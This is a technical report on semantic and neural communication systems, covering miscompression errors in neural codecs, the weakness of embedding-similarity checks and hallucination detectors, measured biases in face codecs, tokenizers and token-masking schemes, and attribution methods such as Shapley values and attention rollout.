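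*Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression* (Hofer and Böhme, 2025) measures how common these errors are. Three trained labellers compared 10,828 reconstructions from six codecs with the originals, and marked a change only if it affected the meaning and the picture gave viewers no reason to expect it. They found 18,019 such changes. At about 0.25 bits per pixel, 47% to 69% of images contained at least one, depending on the codec. At about 0.75 bits per pixel, the range was 3% to 26%. The lowest figure came from a codec without a generative decoder, although it may have done better only because it used more bits.

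These rates are probably too high for ordinary photographs, because Hofer and Böhme first removed pictures unlikely to contain miscompressions. The judgements are also subjective. When all three labellers examined the same images, they agreed only 58% of the time on whether an image contained any miscompression. On the other hand, many semantic systems aim for far fewer bits per pixel than these codecs, so their decoders would have to generate more of the detail. Certain errors also affect some groups of people more than others, which makes them a matter of bias.

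*When the Codec Hallucinates* (Hofer and Böhme, 2026) then tested how people react. The study showed 115 computer science students original pictures alongside versions supposedly received through social media, and told them that the two were not identical. On a six-point scale, the students rated miscompressed pictures about one point more likely than comparable pictures to cause misunderstandings, and the differences about one point more likely to come from deliberate editing. With JPEG, the students more often recognised the damage as distortion. Hofer and Böhme chose the examples by hand, so the size of these effects may not hold for miscompressions in general.

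Some students missed the changes even with the original beside the altered version. One of the most frequently overlooked examples was a scene in Paris in which a crowd became unrecognisable and people on the grass disappeared. The recipient of a real transmission would have no original to compare it with and no warning that anything had changed.

Compression can cause such errors without a neural network. In 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel found that Xerox scanners were altering numbers in scanned documents. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that a room dimension in one building plan changed from 21.11 m to 14.13 m. Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox* attributes the problem to a setting that used JBIG2, a compression format that can store one image of a character and reuse it for others that look similar. Once Kriesel knew which setting was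 responsible, the format's published rules largely explained the error, whereas a neural codec has no comparable rules to look up.

### Comparing meanings by their embeddings

The obvious remedy is to check the meaning itself. A model can turn each text into an embedding, a latent vector intended to represent the meaning of the whole. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

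cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A system would accept a reconstruction if its similarity to the source were above some threshold. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes Sim32, a trained network that replaces the checksum with a similarity test. It lets a receiver accept packets with bit errors if it rates their meaning as accurate. This reduces retransmissions on noisy links, but the system then depends on the network to determine what counts as the same meaning.

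Similarity scores can be a poor guide to small but important changes in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one stating that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96. When one sentence is negated, the similarity is 0.98. A threshold low enough to accept the harmless rewording would therefore also accept the reversal. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to measures that mostly reflect topic, which a sentence and its negation share. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports similar difficulty when subject and object are exchanged or an adjective is attached to the wrong noun.

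The embedding may still contain the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined a model that matches text with images and found that adding "not" to a phrase shifted its vector by 31% of the vector's length. If the two vectors are equally long, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95, so a substantial shift barely lowers the score. The shift was also fairly consistent across concepts, and using it to rank images for negated phrases worked better than chance (0.70, where chance is 0.50). In this model, at least, comparing vectors by cosine loses much of the information about negation that the encoder kept.

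The most direct test of whether similarity scores can reveal errors comes from outside communications research. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) studied systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. The detector was meant to flag hallucinations, or answers the documents did not support. It averaged three scores: the embedding distance between the answer and the nearest document, a second model's estimate of whether the document implied the answer, and the share of words in the answer with no close match in the document. A higher average meant a more suspicious answer.

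Sinha set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the rate of missed errors predictable. The method scores a set of known hallucinations and uses one of the lowest scores as the threshold. With 595 examples and a target of catching 95%, it uses the 30th lowest. About 95% of new hallucinations should then score at least that high, provided they come from the same source as the examples. This guarantee limits missed hallucinations but not false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would satisfy it.

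On realistic errors, the detector came close to doing that:

| Test set | Origin of the wrong answers | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Written by several language models | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

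On Natural Questions, faithful answers had an average score of 0.110 and swapped ones 0.493, and a threshold of 0.474 separated them cleanly. On HaluEval, the averages were much closer, at 0.302 for faithful answers and 0.332 for hallucinated ones. Catching 95% of the hallucinations required lowering the threshold to 0.060, which also flagged every faithful answer. A threshold that caught 80% still flagged 90% of faithful answers, and a larger embedding model from OpenAI did no better than the original.

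A language model detected hallucinations much better than embedding similarity did. Sinha also gave HaluEval examples to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and asked whether each answer was faithful to its document. GPT-4o-mini caught only 67% of the hallucinations, but it wrongly flagged just 7% of the faithful answers. When Sinha set the embedding detector to catch the same share of hallucinations, it wrongly flagged about 78% of the faithful answers.

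Sinha's percentages do not apply to a communication link, because the study involved neither source compression nor a noisy channel. Still, checking an answer against a document is like checking a reconstruction against its source. A sender could do this by running a copy of the decoder, but a receiver does not have the source, so its alarms need other evidence.

The contrast between swapped and realistic errors probably applies to communication systems too. Random bit errors often replace a word with an unrelated one, much as Sinha's swapped answers replaced the right content with something out of place. When an encoder misses a negation or a language model guesses a dose, the topic stays the same. Engineers who tested a similarity check only on channel noise could therefore greatly overestimate how well it would detect the models' own mistakes.

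Other kinds of detector also have trouble with confident errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two language models. The detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident wrong ones. For errors that persisted however the question was phrased, signals from inside the model were more informative than signals from its output. These experiments also involved question answering, but they give some reason to examine an encoder's latent vectors as well as the finished reconstruction.

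### Protecting the category first

Some engineers try to make errors less damaging instead of detecting them. *Semantics-Aware Hierarchical Token Communication* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that token numbers are arbitrary, so a few wrong bits can turn "cat" into "jet". Its system, H-TokCom, renumbers the vocabulary so that likely errors produce tokens closer in meaning to the originals.

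The vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, each encoded in 16 bits. H-TokCom groups tokens with similar embeddings into 4,096 clusters of up to 16. The first 12 bits of each code identify the cluster and the last four identify the token within it. If the first 12 arrive correctly, an error in the last four can only produce another token from the same cluster.

Renumbering alone gives limited protection. Twelve of the 16 bits identify the cluster, so if exactly one bit is wrong and all are equally vulnerable, there is a three in four chance that it is a cluster bit. H-TokCom gives neighbouring clusters in its ordering, which tend to have related meanings, codes that differ by one bit. But at most two of the 12 possible one-bit errors in a cluster code lead to a neighbour. H-TokCom therefore also sends the cluster bits with more power, taking it from the other four bits.

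Lee and colleagues simulated the system on 30 sentences from each of three datasets. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 decibels, average similarity between sent and received image captions rose from 0.206 to 0.279, with comparable gains on the other two datasets. Both scores are low, so many received sentences were probably still badly damaged. The scores are also cosine similarities between sentence embeddings, so they may miss changes such as a reversed instruction. Lee and colleagues also tested using a language model to repair sentences instead of renumbering. At low signal strength, this helped little and sometimes lowered the score, because the model could produce natural sentences with the wrong meaning.

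H-TokCom may also make the remaining errors harder to notice. A reader can tell that something is wrong with "the jet slept on the sofa", but not with "the dog slept on the sofa" when the original word was "cat". This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues did not ask anyone to look for errors. The risk would be greatest where similar tokens call for different actions. Embeddings often place words that appear in similar contexts close together, so two digits could easily end up in the same cluster. An error in the last four bits might then change a dose from 5 mg to 8 mg, and neither the reader nor a similarity score would be likely to detect it.

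## What biases have been measured, and did finding them require explaining the model?

Researchers measure bias by sorting content by group, putting all of it through the same system and comparing the results. They have done this for compressed photographs of faces, text tokens and speech, mostly without a radio link. There is less evidence on systems in which a large model fills in what the sender left out, although some published designs show how bias could arise there.

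### Nine codecs and four groups of faces

In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine neural image codecs on faces: five variational autoencoders, three versions of one diffusion codec, and HiFiC, the codec that changed digits in Hofer and Böhme's pictures. HiFiC is trained as a generative adversarial network (GAN), against a second network that learns to distinguish its reconstructions from real photographs. All nine are specialised codecs for images of 64 by 64 pixels rather than large pretrained models, but like many semantic systems they send very little data. At the lowest rate in the study, about 0.01 bits per pixel, a whole face takes about 41 bits.

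The test faces came from a dataset that sorts people into four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. It also has labels for six features, namely skin type, eye type, hair type, hair colour, lips and nose. Skin types follow the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). For each feature, Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise it, ran the classifier on the reconstructed faces and calculated its accuracy for each group. Their measure of bias is the largest gap between any two groups:

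Bias = max over groups a, b of [accuracy(a) − accuracy(b)]

If the classifier were right for 95%, 94%, 93% and 60% of the faces in the four groups, the bias would be 35 percentage points. For skin type, any answer counted as right if at least 5% of the person's group had that type. Types 5 and 6 are both common in the African group, so a codec could lighten a face from 6 to 5 without affecting the score, and only larger changes would be recorded.

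Qiu and colleagues first tried the usual measures of picture quality. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on the average squared pixel error, and structural similarity were both nearly identical for all four groups at every bitrate. A third score, from a network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity, was slightly worse for African faces. Skin-type accuracy, however, fell sharply for African faces at low bitrates and stayed fairly stable for the other groups. Bias also rose for hair type, mainly against African faces, and for eye type, against Asian faces.

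PSNR can miss such a change. Suppose skin fills half of a picture and a codec makes all of it 20 levels lighter on a scale of 0 to 255. The average squared error is ½ × 20² = 200, and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(255²/200), or about 25 decibels. A second codec makes each pixel about 14 levels too light or too dark at random. Its average squared error is also about 200, so its PSNR is about the same, but the errors cancel out across the skin, which keeps its overall colour.

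The classifier could have been wrong, so Qiu and colleagues asked people to judge skin type. One group of 100 participants labeled 60 original African faces, and another 100 labeled the same faces after one of the codecs had compressed them to about 0.02 bits per pixel. Accuracy fell by 32%, and the participants tended to see the compressed faces as lighter. This confirms that the codec changed how the faces looked, but not the gap between groups, because the participants saw only African faces.

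### Tracing the cause to the training data and the classifier

Retraining the codecs on racially balanced data did not reliably reduce the bias. They had originally learned from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which more than 70% of the faces are white, so Qiu and colleagues retrained them on two balanced datasets, FaceARG and FairFace. With FaceARG, one codec showed less bias at intermediate bitrates but not below about 0.1 bits per pixel. With FairFace, bias did not fall and sometimes rose. Qiu and colleagues suggest that skin types were still unevenly represented within each group, or that FairFace's more varied poses made its faces harder to compress.

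They then trained codecs only on African faces. Bias fell for one codec, GaussianMix-Attn, but not significantly for the others. They attribute this to the majority skin type within the group, which still dominated. FaceARG has no skin-type labels, but in the test dataset 58% of African faces are type 5 and 39% are type 6. A codec trained on a similar mixture might therefore make type 6 faces too light. This can't be the whole explanation, because a shift from type 6 to type 5 doesn't lower the score.

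Training GaussianMix-Attn only on African faces of type 6 helped more. The reconstructions looked closer to the originals, and the classifier's accuracy improved. But the training pictures came from the same dataset as the test pictures, so similar photography may explain some of the improvement. The classifier still labelled 30% of the type 6 faces as type 3.

A codec trained only on faces with the darkest skin type was unlikely to produce a much lighter one, so Qiu and colleagues tested the classifier by blurring the original photographs without compressing them. The classifier then assigned more than 30% of African faces to a skin type that was rare in their group, compared with at most 6% of faces in other groups. Many neural codecs blur faces at low bitrates, so part of the measured bias came from the classifier. This would also explain why the classifier's accuracy fell further than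 the human participants' did. Nobody tested whether blur also affects people's judgement of skin type.

The paper describes the classifier's training in two ways, so it is hard to tell how surprising its weakness is. An appendix describes separate classifiers for each codec and bitrate, trained on decompressed images, while the discussion describes a single classifier for all bitrates. A classifier trained only on sharp photographs would be much more likely to misclassify blurred ones.

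Bias also differed between types of codec. The diffusion codecs had the most bias for skin type and HiFiC the least, while for eye type the order was reversed. HiFiC kept skin colour well but added details that were not in the original faces. HiFiC was the only GAN codec in the study, and the diffusion codecs shared one design, so these differences could be due to other features of the particular codecs and do not show that either type is fairer in general.

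### Faces in less than a kilobyte

A later study, *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (Hurtik and Sochor, 2026), measured whether a compressed face still identifies the right person. It compared codecs for storing a face in a barcode on an identity document, using a face-recognition model to check each reconstruction. Hurtik and Sochor calculated the model's equal error rate for each group, which is the error rate at the threshold where the model rejects genuine matches as often as it accepts false ones. They defined the gap between groups as the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

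The table gives this gap in percentage points for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people in Color FERET, a dataset of controlled photographs, with ArcFace as the recognition model.

| Codec | Gap at 1,024 bytes | Gap at 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| JPEG-AI (neural) | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| WebP (conventional) | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Hurtik and Sochor's neural codec | 0.42 | 0.54 |
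| JPEG (conventional) | 0.58 | 12.30 |
| JPEG 2000 (conventional) | 3.62 | 9.93 |

Every codec widened the gap, and the worst results came from older formats that use no neural network, so bias isn't limited to learned encoders. JPEG 2000's poor result may partly reflect its settings, since its overall error rate fell when Hurtik and Sochor used larger greyscale pictures and adjusted other options.

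The small gaps for neural codecs do not contradict Qiu and colleagues' findings. Even 512 bytes (4,096 bits) is about 100 times what a face took at the lowest rate in their study. The two studies also address different questions, because a face can become lighter and still match the right person. Hurtik and Sochor found a small change of this kind in their own codec, which made the darkest third of faces in a second dataset 1.28% brighter and the lightest third 0.23% brighter, with no sign that this affected recognition.

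The choice of statistic can also determine whether compression appears to worsen a disparity. With EdgeFace, a weaker recognition model, the error rate on original pictures was 0.28% for White people and 0.98% for Black people. With JPEG 2000 at 1,024 bytes, the rates were 5.19% and 9.85%. The difference between the groups grew from 0.70 to 4.66 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 3.5 to 1.9. The difference is probably more useful here, because it corresponds to the number of additional people who would have trouble at a checkpoint.

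JPEG 2000 also had little effect on the gap between groups in false matches. When Hurtik and Sochor set the threshold so that 1% of comparisons between different people passed as matches, the gap was 2.87 points for original pictures and 2.63 for JPEG 2000. The compression instead harmed some groups by making the system fail to recognise them more often.

Hurtik and Sochor's attempt to measure bias by skin tone shows how much these tests depend on good labels. The skin-tone labels in the second dataset came from a model whose errors varied with skin tone. The three darkest categories contained only 4, 7 and 5 people. Hurtik and Sochor left out the smallest and estimated that JPEG 2000 multiplied the remaining gap by 12.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 46.6. The gap clearly increased, but the interval is too wide to establish by how much.

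The researchers also had to choose the recognition model for evaluating their own codec carefully. Part of the codec's training used EdgeFace to define identity preservation, so EdgeFace could not provide an independent test of the result.

### Languages that need more tokens

The clearest measurements of bias in large-model encoders concern tokenizers. In LLM-SC, the text system described earlier, a language model's tokenizer is the semantic encoder. It discards nothing, so any bias is in the cost of sending a message. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured this cost with 2,009 sentences that professional translators had rendered into many languages. For each language L, they divided the total number of tokens by the total for the same sentences in English:

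P(L) = (tokens in L) / (tokens in English)

They tested nine tokenizers on 25 combinations of Indian language and script. These are some of the results:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer, used by GPT-4o, greatly reduced the number of tokens needed for most of these languages but slightly increased it for Santali. The figure for Sarvam-30B, from a company that builds models for Indian languages, was at most 2.5 for all 25 combinations.

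Arimbur and colleagues were concerned with the price of using language models, but their results also apply to a link that sends every token using a fixed number of bits. GPT-4o's vocabulary of 200,019 tokens needs 18 bits per token. An average English sentence in the test takes 26 tokens, or about 470 bits, and its Santali translation takes 358 tokens, or about 6,440 bits. Sarvam-30B also needs 18 bits per token, but its tokenizer would reduce the Santali sentence to about 860 bits. A system could save some of these bits by giving common tokens shorter codes, as conventional compression does.

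Longer sequences are also more likely to be corrupted by noise. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of arriving wrong, the English sentence arrives intact 97% of the time and the Santali one 70%. A wrong token in Santali affects a smaller piece of the text, so the difference in lost meaning may be smaller than the difference between these percentages.

Counting tokens reveals the disparity but not its cause. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) trained a separate tokenizer for each language, using the same software, amount of data and vocabulary size. The number of tokens needed for the same content still varied widely between languages, so English-heavy training data cannot be the only reason. Training on translations of the same texts made little difference. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language significantly reduced the disparity,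 as did letting tokens extend across the spaces between words.

A tokenizer that uses fewer tokens for some groups can use more for others. Arimbur and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, an earlier model from the same company, had the lowest ratio for 17 of the 25 combinations. But its ratio for Urdu was 7.41, compared with 1.66 for GPT-4o. It also needed at least 55% more tokens when people wrote Hindi and eight other Indian languages in Latin letters instead of their own scripts, as many do in online messages.

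### Voices, accents and images

Neural audio codecs turn speech recordings into tokens that a large model can use. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) tested seven of them on three datasets of African speech, measuring how much compression harmed word recognition and speaker verification. Scores from models that predict listeners' ratings were a poor guide to this harm, but measures that compare the compressed recording with the original were much more reliable. For faces, however, comparisons with the original failed to detect the problem, so engineers cannot assume that either approach will work for a new kind of content.

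Adjusting only 1% to 3% of each codec's parameters, using about 35 hours of African speech, recovered part of the lost recognition accuracy. This suggests that unsuitable training data was more of a problem than a lack of capacity.

Older codecs are also biased. *On the Language and Gender Biases* (2025) compared neural codecs with those used for telephone networks and internet calls. The neural codecs had larger differences in quality between languages, particularly between Germanic and Romance ones. The telephone codecs had a large difference in quality between male and female voices. An operator who replaced a telephone codec with a neural one might therefore reduce the gender bias but increase the language bias.

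There is less evidence about large image encoders. In their 2026 survey of token communication, Ma and colleagues include CLIP, a model that matches images with text, among the models that can serve as semantic encoders. No study appears to have tested whether a communication system that uses CLIP as its encoder preserves content about different groups equally well. Such a test would need labelled images and a decoder, and it would have to separate the decoder's biases from CLIP's.

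### When the receiver invents the person

Systems that share background knowledge can create bias even if the encoder treats every group the same. A 2023 system by Ma and colleagues separates a picture into features that a person can name. In their example of sending images of staff clothing, only the clothes matter, so the sender leaves out the wearer's gender, skin colour and hairstyle, and the receiver generates them from the shared knowledge base. Ma and colleagues note that the generated features may differ from the real ones, but they don't discuss who would be affected.

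Suppose 80% of the people in the knowledge base have light skin and 20% have dark skin. If the receiver chooses a skin colour at random in those proportions, light-skinned staff keep theirs 80% of the time and dark-skinned staff only 20%. If it always chooses the more common colour, the figures are 100% and 0%. In both cases, people in the minority are more likely to be replaced by someone who looks different.

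The output meets the system's own standard because the clothes are correct, so a test of task performance would miss the bias. One remedy would be to show the clothes on a plain mannequin, so that the receiver doesn't present invented details as real.

### Leaving out predictable words

Text systems can have the same problem. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Iterative Token Detection and Masked Transmission for Wireless Token Communication*, save transmission by leaving out, or masking, words that the receiver should be able to guess. Both ends run BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on either side. The sender hides each word in turn, asks BERT for the probability of every possible word v in that position, and calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

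H = −Σ P(v) · log₂ P(v)

It masks the word with the lowest entropy, recalculates the entropy of the remaining words, and repeats until it has masked a fixed share of the tokens, such as 10% or 30%. The receiver fills each gap with the word to which BERT assigns the highest probability.

If BERT gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the sender may well mask the word. It makes no difference which word the writer used, because this version of the rule uses only the probabilities of the possible words. The receiver always fills in "she" and is right 90% of the time if BERT's probabilities are accurate, but every error falls on sentences about men. Accuracy is 100% for sentences about women and 0% for sentences about men, which is the largest bias possible under Qiu and colleagues' formula.

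The sender can also mask other words in the sentence that could prevent this. In "The nurse said he had finished his shift," BERT can predict "he" with confidence while "his" is visible, so the sender masks "he". With "he" hidden, BERT may then predict "her" instead of "his", and if its confidence is high enough, the sender masks "his" as well. The received sentence then contains no evidence of the nurse's gender, and the receiver reconstructs it as "The nurse said she had finished her shift."

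A longer version of the work, *Context-Aware Wireless Token Communication via Joint Token Masking and Detection* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), does take the true word into account, though only when deciding how many words to mask. The order still depends on entropy alone. Masking a word leaves more power for the others, so the sender compares two estimates:

- if it masks the word: Q(n + 1) × P(true word)
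- if it sends the word: Q(n)

Here n is the number of words already masked and Q is the chance that all the transmitted words arrive correctly. One version of the rule stops masking once sending the next word would be better. Suppose masking one more word raises Q by 20%. For "she", the ratio of the first estimate to the second is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the sender masks it. For "he", the ratio is 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12, so the sender transmits it, and the rule would therefore protect the rarer word.

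Shin and colleagues adopted a different version, which compares geometric means over all the words considered so far. The sender keeps masking as long as the product of the ratios is above 1. If the sender has already masked 20 easy words, each with a probability of 0.98, the product is about 26. Multiplying by 0.12 for "he" still leaves about 3, so the sender masks "he" even though BERT would get it wrong.

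They chose the averaging rule because it gave better results overall. The table shows the share of words masked and the average similarity between sent and received text in their simulations with European Parliament proceedings.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Stop at first bad word: masked | Similarity | Averaging rule: masked | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 20% | 0.35 | 78% | 0.42 |
| 5 dB | 17% | 0.62 | 51% | 0.70 |
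| 10 dB | 12% | 0.80 | 29% | 0.86 |
| 15 dB | 6% | 0.92 | 12% | 0.94 |

The scores are cosine similarities between embeddings, which may barely change when "he" becomes "she". Shin and colleagues did not test pronouns or compare groups, so the size of any bias in their system is unknown. Any such bias would depend on BERT's probabilities and on how many other words were easier to predict.

The sender could prevent many of these errors with little extra work. It has both the original text and the model that the receiver will use, so it could check BERT's guess before masking a word and transmit the word if the guess is wrong. The check would fail only when noise changed the surrounding words and therefore the receiver's guess. Image systems could need a similar safeguard. *LaMI-GO* (2024) describes a scheme that aims to drop low-entropy parts of an image's representation and relies on a diffusion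 model at the receiver to restore them.

### How far testing from outside can go

Finding the measured biases did not require explaining a model. Qiu and colleagues used labelled faces, and Arimbur and colleagues used translated sentences. The possible bias in the masking scheme can be inferred from its published rule, without knowing how BERT computes its probabilities.

To trace the causes, Qiu and colleagues changed the training data, blurred the inputs and asked people to check the outputs. These further experiments did not involve looking inside the networks either. They did not establish whether the encoder discarded the information about skin type or the decoder failed to use it, and Qiu and colleagues left that question to future work. An engineer would need the answer to decide which half of the codec to repair.

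Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Structural Analysis of Implicit Biases in Large Language Models*, used a model's internal values to look for bias. Their method detects stereotypes in text from language models and does not involve transmission. One part changes only a social attribute in the prompt, such as gender or occupation, and compares the probability of an output before and after the change. Another part alters the model's attention weights for the words that express the attribute and measures how much the meaning of the output shifts. The method reached 84.7% accuracy on a standard test of stereotypes, compared with 78.5% for the next best method. Zhang and colleagues did not report results without the attention step, so it is unclear whether looking inside the model contributed to the improvement.

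Comparing groups from outside the model finds only the differences someone thought to measure. Qiu and colleagues looked at reconstructed faces before deciding which features to test. Their dataset had no labels for hearing aids or headscarves, so a codec that removed either could have passed all their tests.

Their method of tracing causes would also be hard to apply to a large model. They could retrain a small codec on different faces and see what changed, but even a developer could seldom repeat a large model's pretraining just to test one explanation. Changing parts of the input and observing which changes affect the output takes much less computation.

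## What can heat maps, importance scores and rules reveal?

Attribution methods score each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a latent number, for how much it contributed to the output. Engineers often draw these scores as a heat map. The 2023 LAM-SC paper suggested two remedies, heat maps and a set of if-then fuzzy rules. Neither requires retraining the model, but both can produce explanations that are convincing and wrong.

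### Dividing an output among the inputs

Suppose a model turns the inputs x₁, …, x_d into a number f(x), such as its confidence that a picture contains a cyclist. The simplest score for input i is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the confidence changes per small change in that input. Gradients can be misleading when the model is already certain. Suppose f(x) = min(x, 1), where x is the amount of evidence for a cyclist. At x = 2, the gradient is 0 because a slight change in x doesn't change the output, even though the evidence accounts for all of the model's confidence.

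Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a blank picture, to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full output.

Grad-CAM scores regions of a picture. A layer in a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps A¹, A², …, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the score yᶜ for class c, averages it over the Z positions in each map to get a weight, and adds up the weighted maps:

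wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  heat map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

The maximum removes negative values, so regions that count against the class do not appear.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula as

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S, minus its output given none. The value φᵢ is the average change in output from adding i when the inputs are added one at a time in random order.

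Suppose a receiver detects cyclists using three features: a bicycle, a rider and a helmet. Its confidence is 0% with no features. With one feature, it is 36% for the bicycle, 12% for the rider and 0% for the helmet. With two, it is 90% for the bicycle and rider, 60% for the bicycle and helmet, and 24% for the rider and helmet. With all three, it is 96%. The table shows how many percentage points each feature adds for each order in which they can be introduced.

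| Order | Bicycle | Rider | Helmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, rider, helmet | 36 | 54 | 6 |
| Bicycle, helmet, rider | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Rider, bicycle, helmet | 78 | 12 | 6 |
| Rider, helmet, bicycle | 72 | 12 | 12 |
| Helmet, bicycle, rider | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| Helmet, rider, bicycle | 72 | 24 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **59** | **29** | **8** |

The averages add up to 96. Removing one feature at a time from the full set would instead give scores of 72, 36 and 6, which add up to 114. This total is higher because the features contribute more together than separately, and removing them one at a time counts some of their joint effect more than once.

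An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the inputs. Three features have eight subsets, but many vision models divide a picture into 196 patches, which have about 10⁵⁹ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Beyond that, programs estimate the values from a sample of random orders of the inputs.

Attributions also depend on the baseline, the input used to represent absent features. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both answers are correct for their baselines. In a communication system, an absent feature could be represented by zero, an average value or whatever the decoder would fill in, and each choice may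 produce a different heat map for the same transmission.

### Explaining the sender or the receiver

An engineer can use attribution to study why the encoder kept part of a picture or why the decoder produced a particular output. For the encoder, f would be the score that determined whether to send that part, and the inputs would be the original pixels. For the decoder, f could be the colour of one point in the reconstruction or a classifier's confidence at the receiver, and the inputs would be the received numbers.

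Explanations of the encoder and of the receiver's model can highlight different parts of an image. An encoder might keep a shop sign because of its sharp edges, even though the receiver's hazard detector does not use signs. A heat map for the detector would correctly give the sign a low score, but it would not show why the encoder used bits on the sign and dropped a cyclist.

Many transmitters already compute importance scores to decide which parts of a message to send, or which parts get more power or bits. If a sender transmits only the highest-scoring parts, the scores determine the selection, but they do not show why each part received its score or whether the receiver needed that part.

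### Three ways to score importance

Attention weights are the cheapest scores, because a transformer computes them whenever it runs. Ma and colleagues describe the calculation. Each token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, and token i combines information from all the tokens j:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)  and  outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here dₖ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax function makes the weights aᵢⱼ positive and makes them sum to 1. A vision transformer treats each patch of a picture as a token. It also adds a class token and uses that token's final vector to classify the picture. Several communication systems rank patches by how much attention they get from the class token in the last layer.

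Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* that this ranking often favours the background. In their system, a small transformer at the sender selects patches and a much larger one at the server classifies the picture. They suggest that by the last layer each token has absorbed so much information from the others that it no longer represents only its own patch.

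Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the weights through all L layers:

R = (A_L + I) ··· (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

Each A is one layer's matrix of attention weights, and the identity matrix I accounts for information that tokens carry forward unchanged. The resulting heat maps centre on the main object, as a person might expect, and look more convincing than those from last-layer attention. But the server classified pictures less accurately when the sender chose patches by rollout than when it used last-layer attention, except when it kept only a few patches.

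Im and colleagues started the multiplication at the seventh of 12 layers, leaving out the noisy early ones, because this gave the server the highest accuracy. The scores are therefore a good guide to which patches help the server, but the experiment does not show how the sender's small model uses those patches.

Tokens that each score low can still matter together. *Semantic-aware Token Selection and Resource Optimization for Communication-efficient Split Federated Fine-tuning* (2026) warns that discarding them may lose subtle context, so its system merges them into one averaged token.

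For text, a sender can score each token's importance by its surprisal under a language model, −log₂ P(token | context). A token with a probability of ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Unlike the entropy rule that Shin and colleagues use for masking, surprisal depends on which word the writer chose. But a misspelling can have high surprisal without mattering to the reader. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Importance-Aware Communications Using Pre-trained Language Models*, used models such as BERT and ChatGPT to rate the importance of data frames, and gave the important ones more transmit power. This lost less meaning than treating all frames equally, but the method doesn't explain the ratings.

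Task gradients measure importance to the receiver's task more directly. *Adaptable Semantic Compression and Resource Allocation for Task-Oriented Communications* (2022) weights features with Grad-CAM's averaged gradients. These gradients depend on the receiver's network, but the sender needs the scores before it transmits, so *Grad-FEC* (2023) trains a small network at the sender to imitate Grad-CAM's scores. A heat map of the imitated scores only approximates Grad-CAM's explanation, and it could be wrong because Grad-CAM's scores are wrong or because the small network imitates them poorly.

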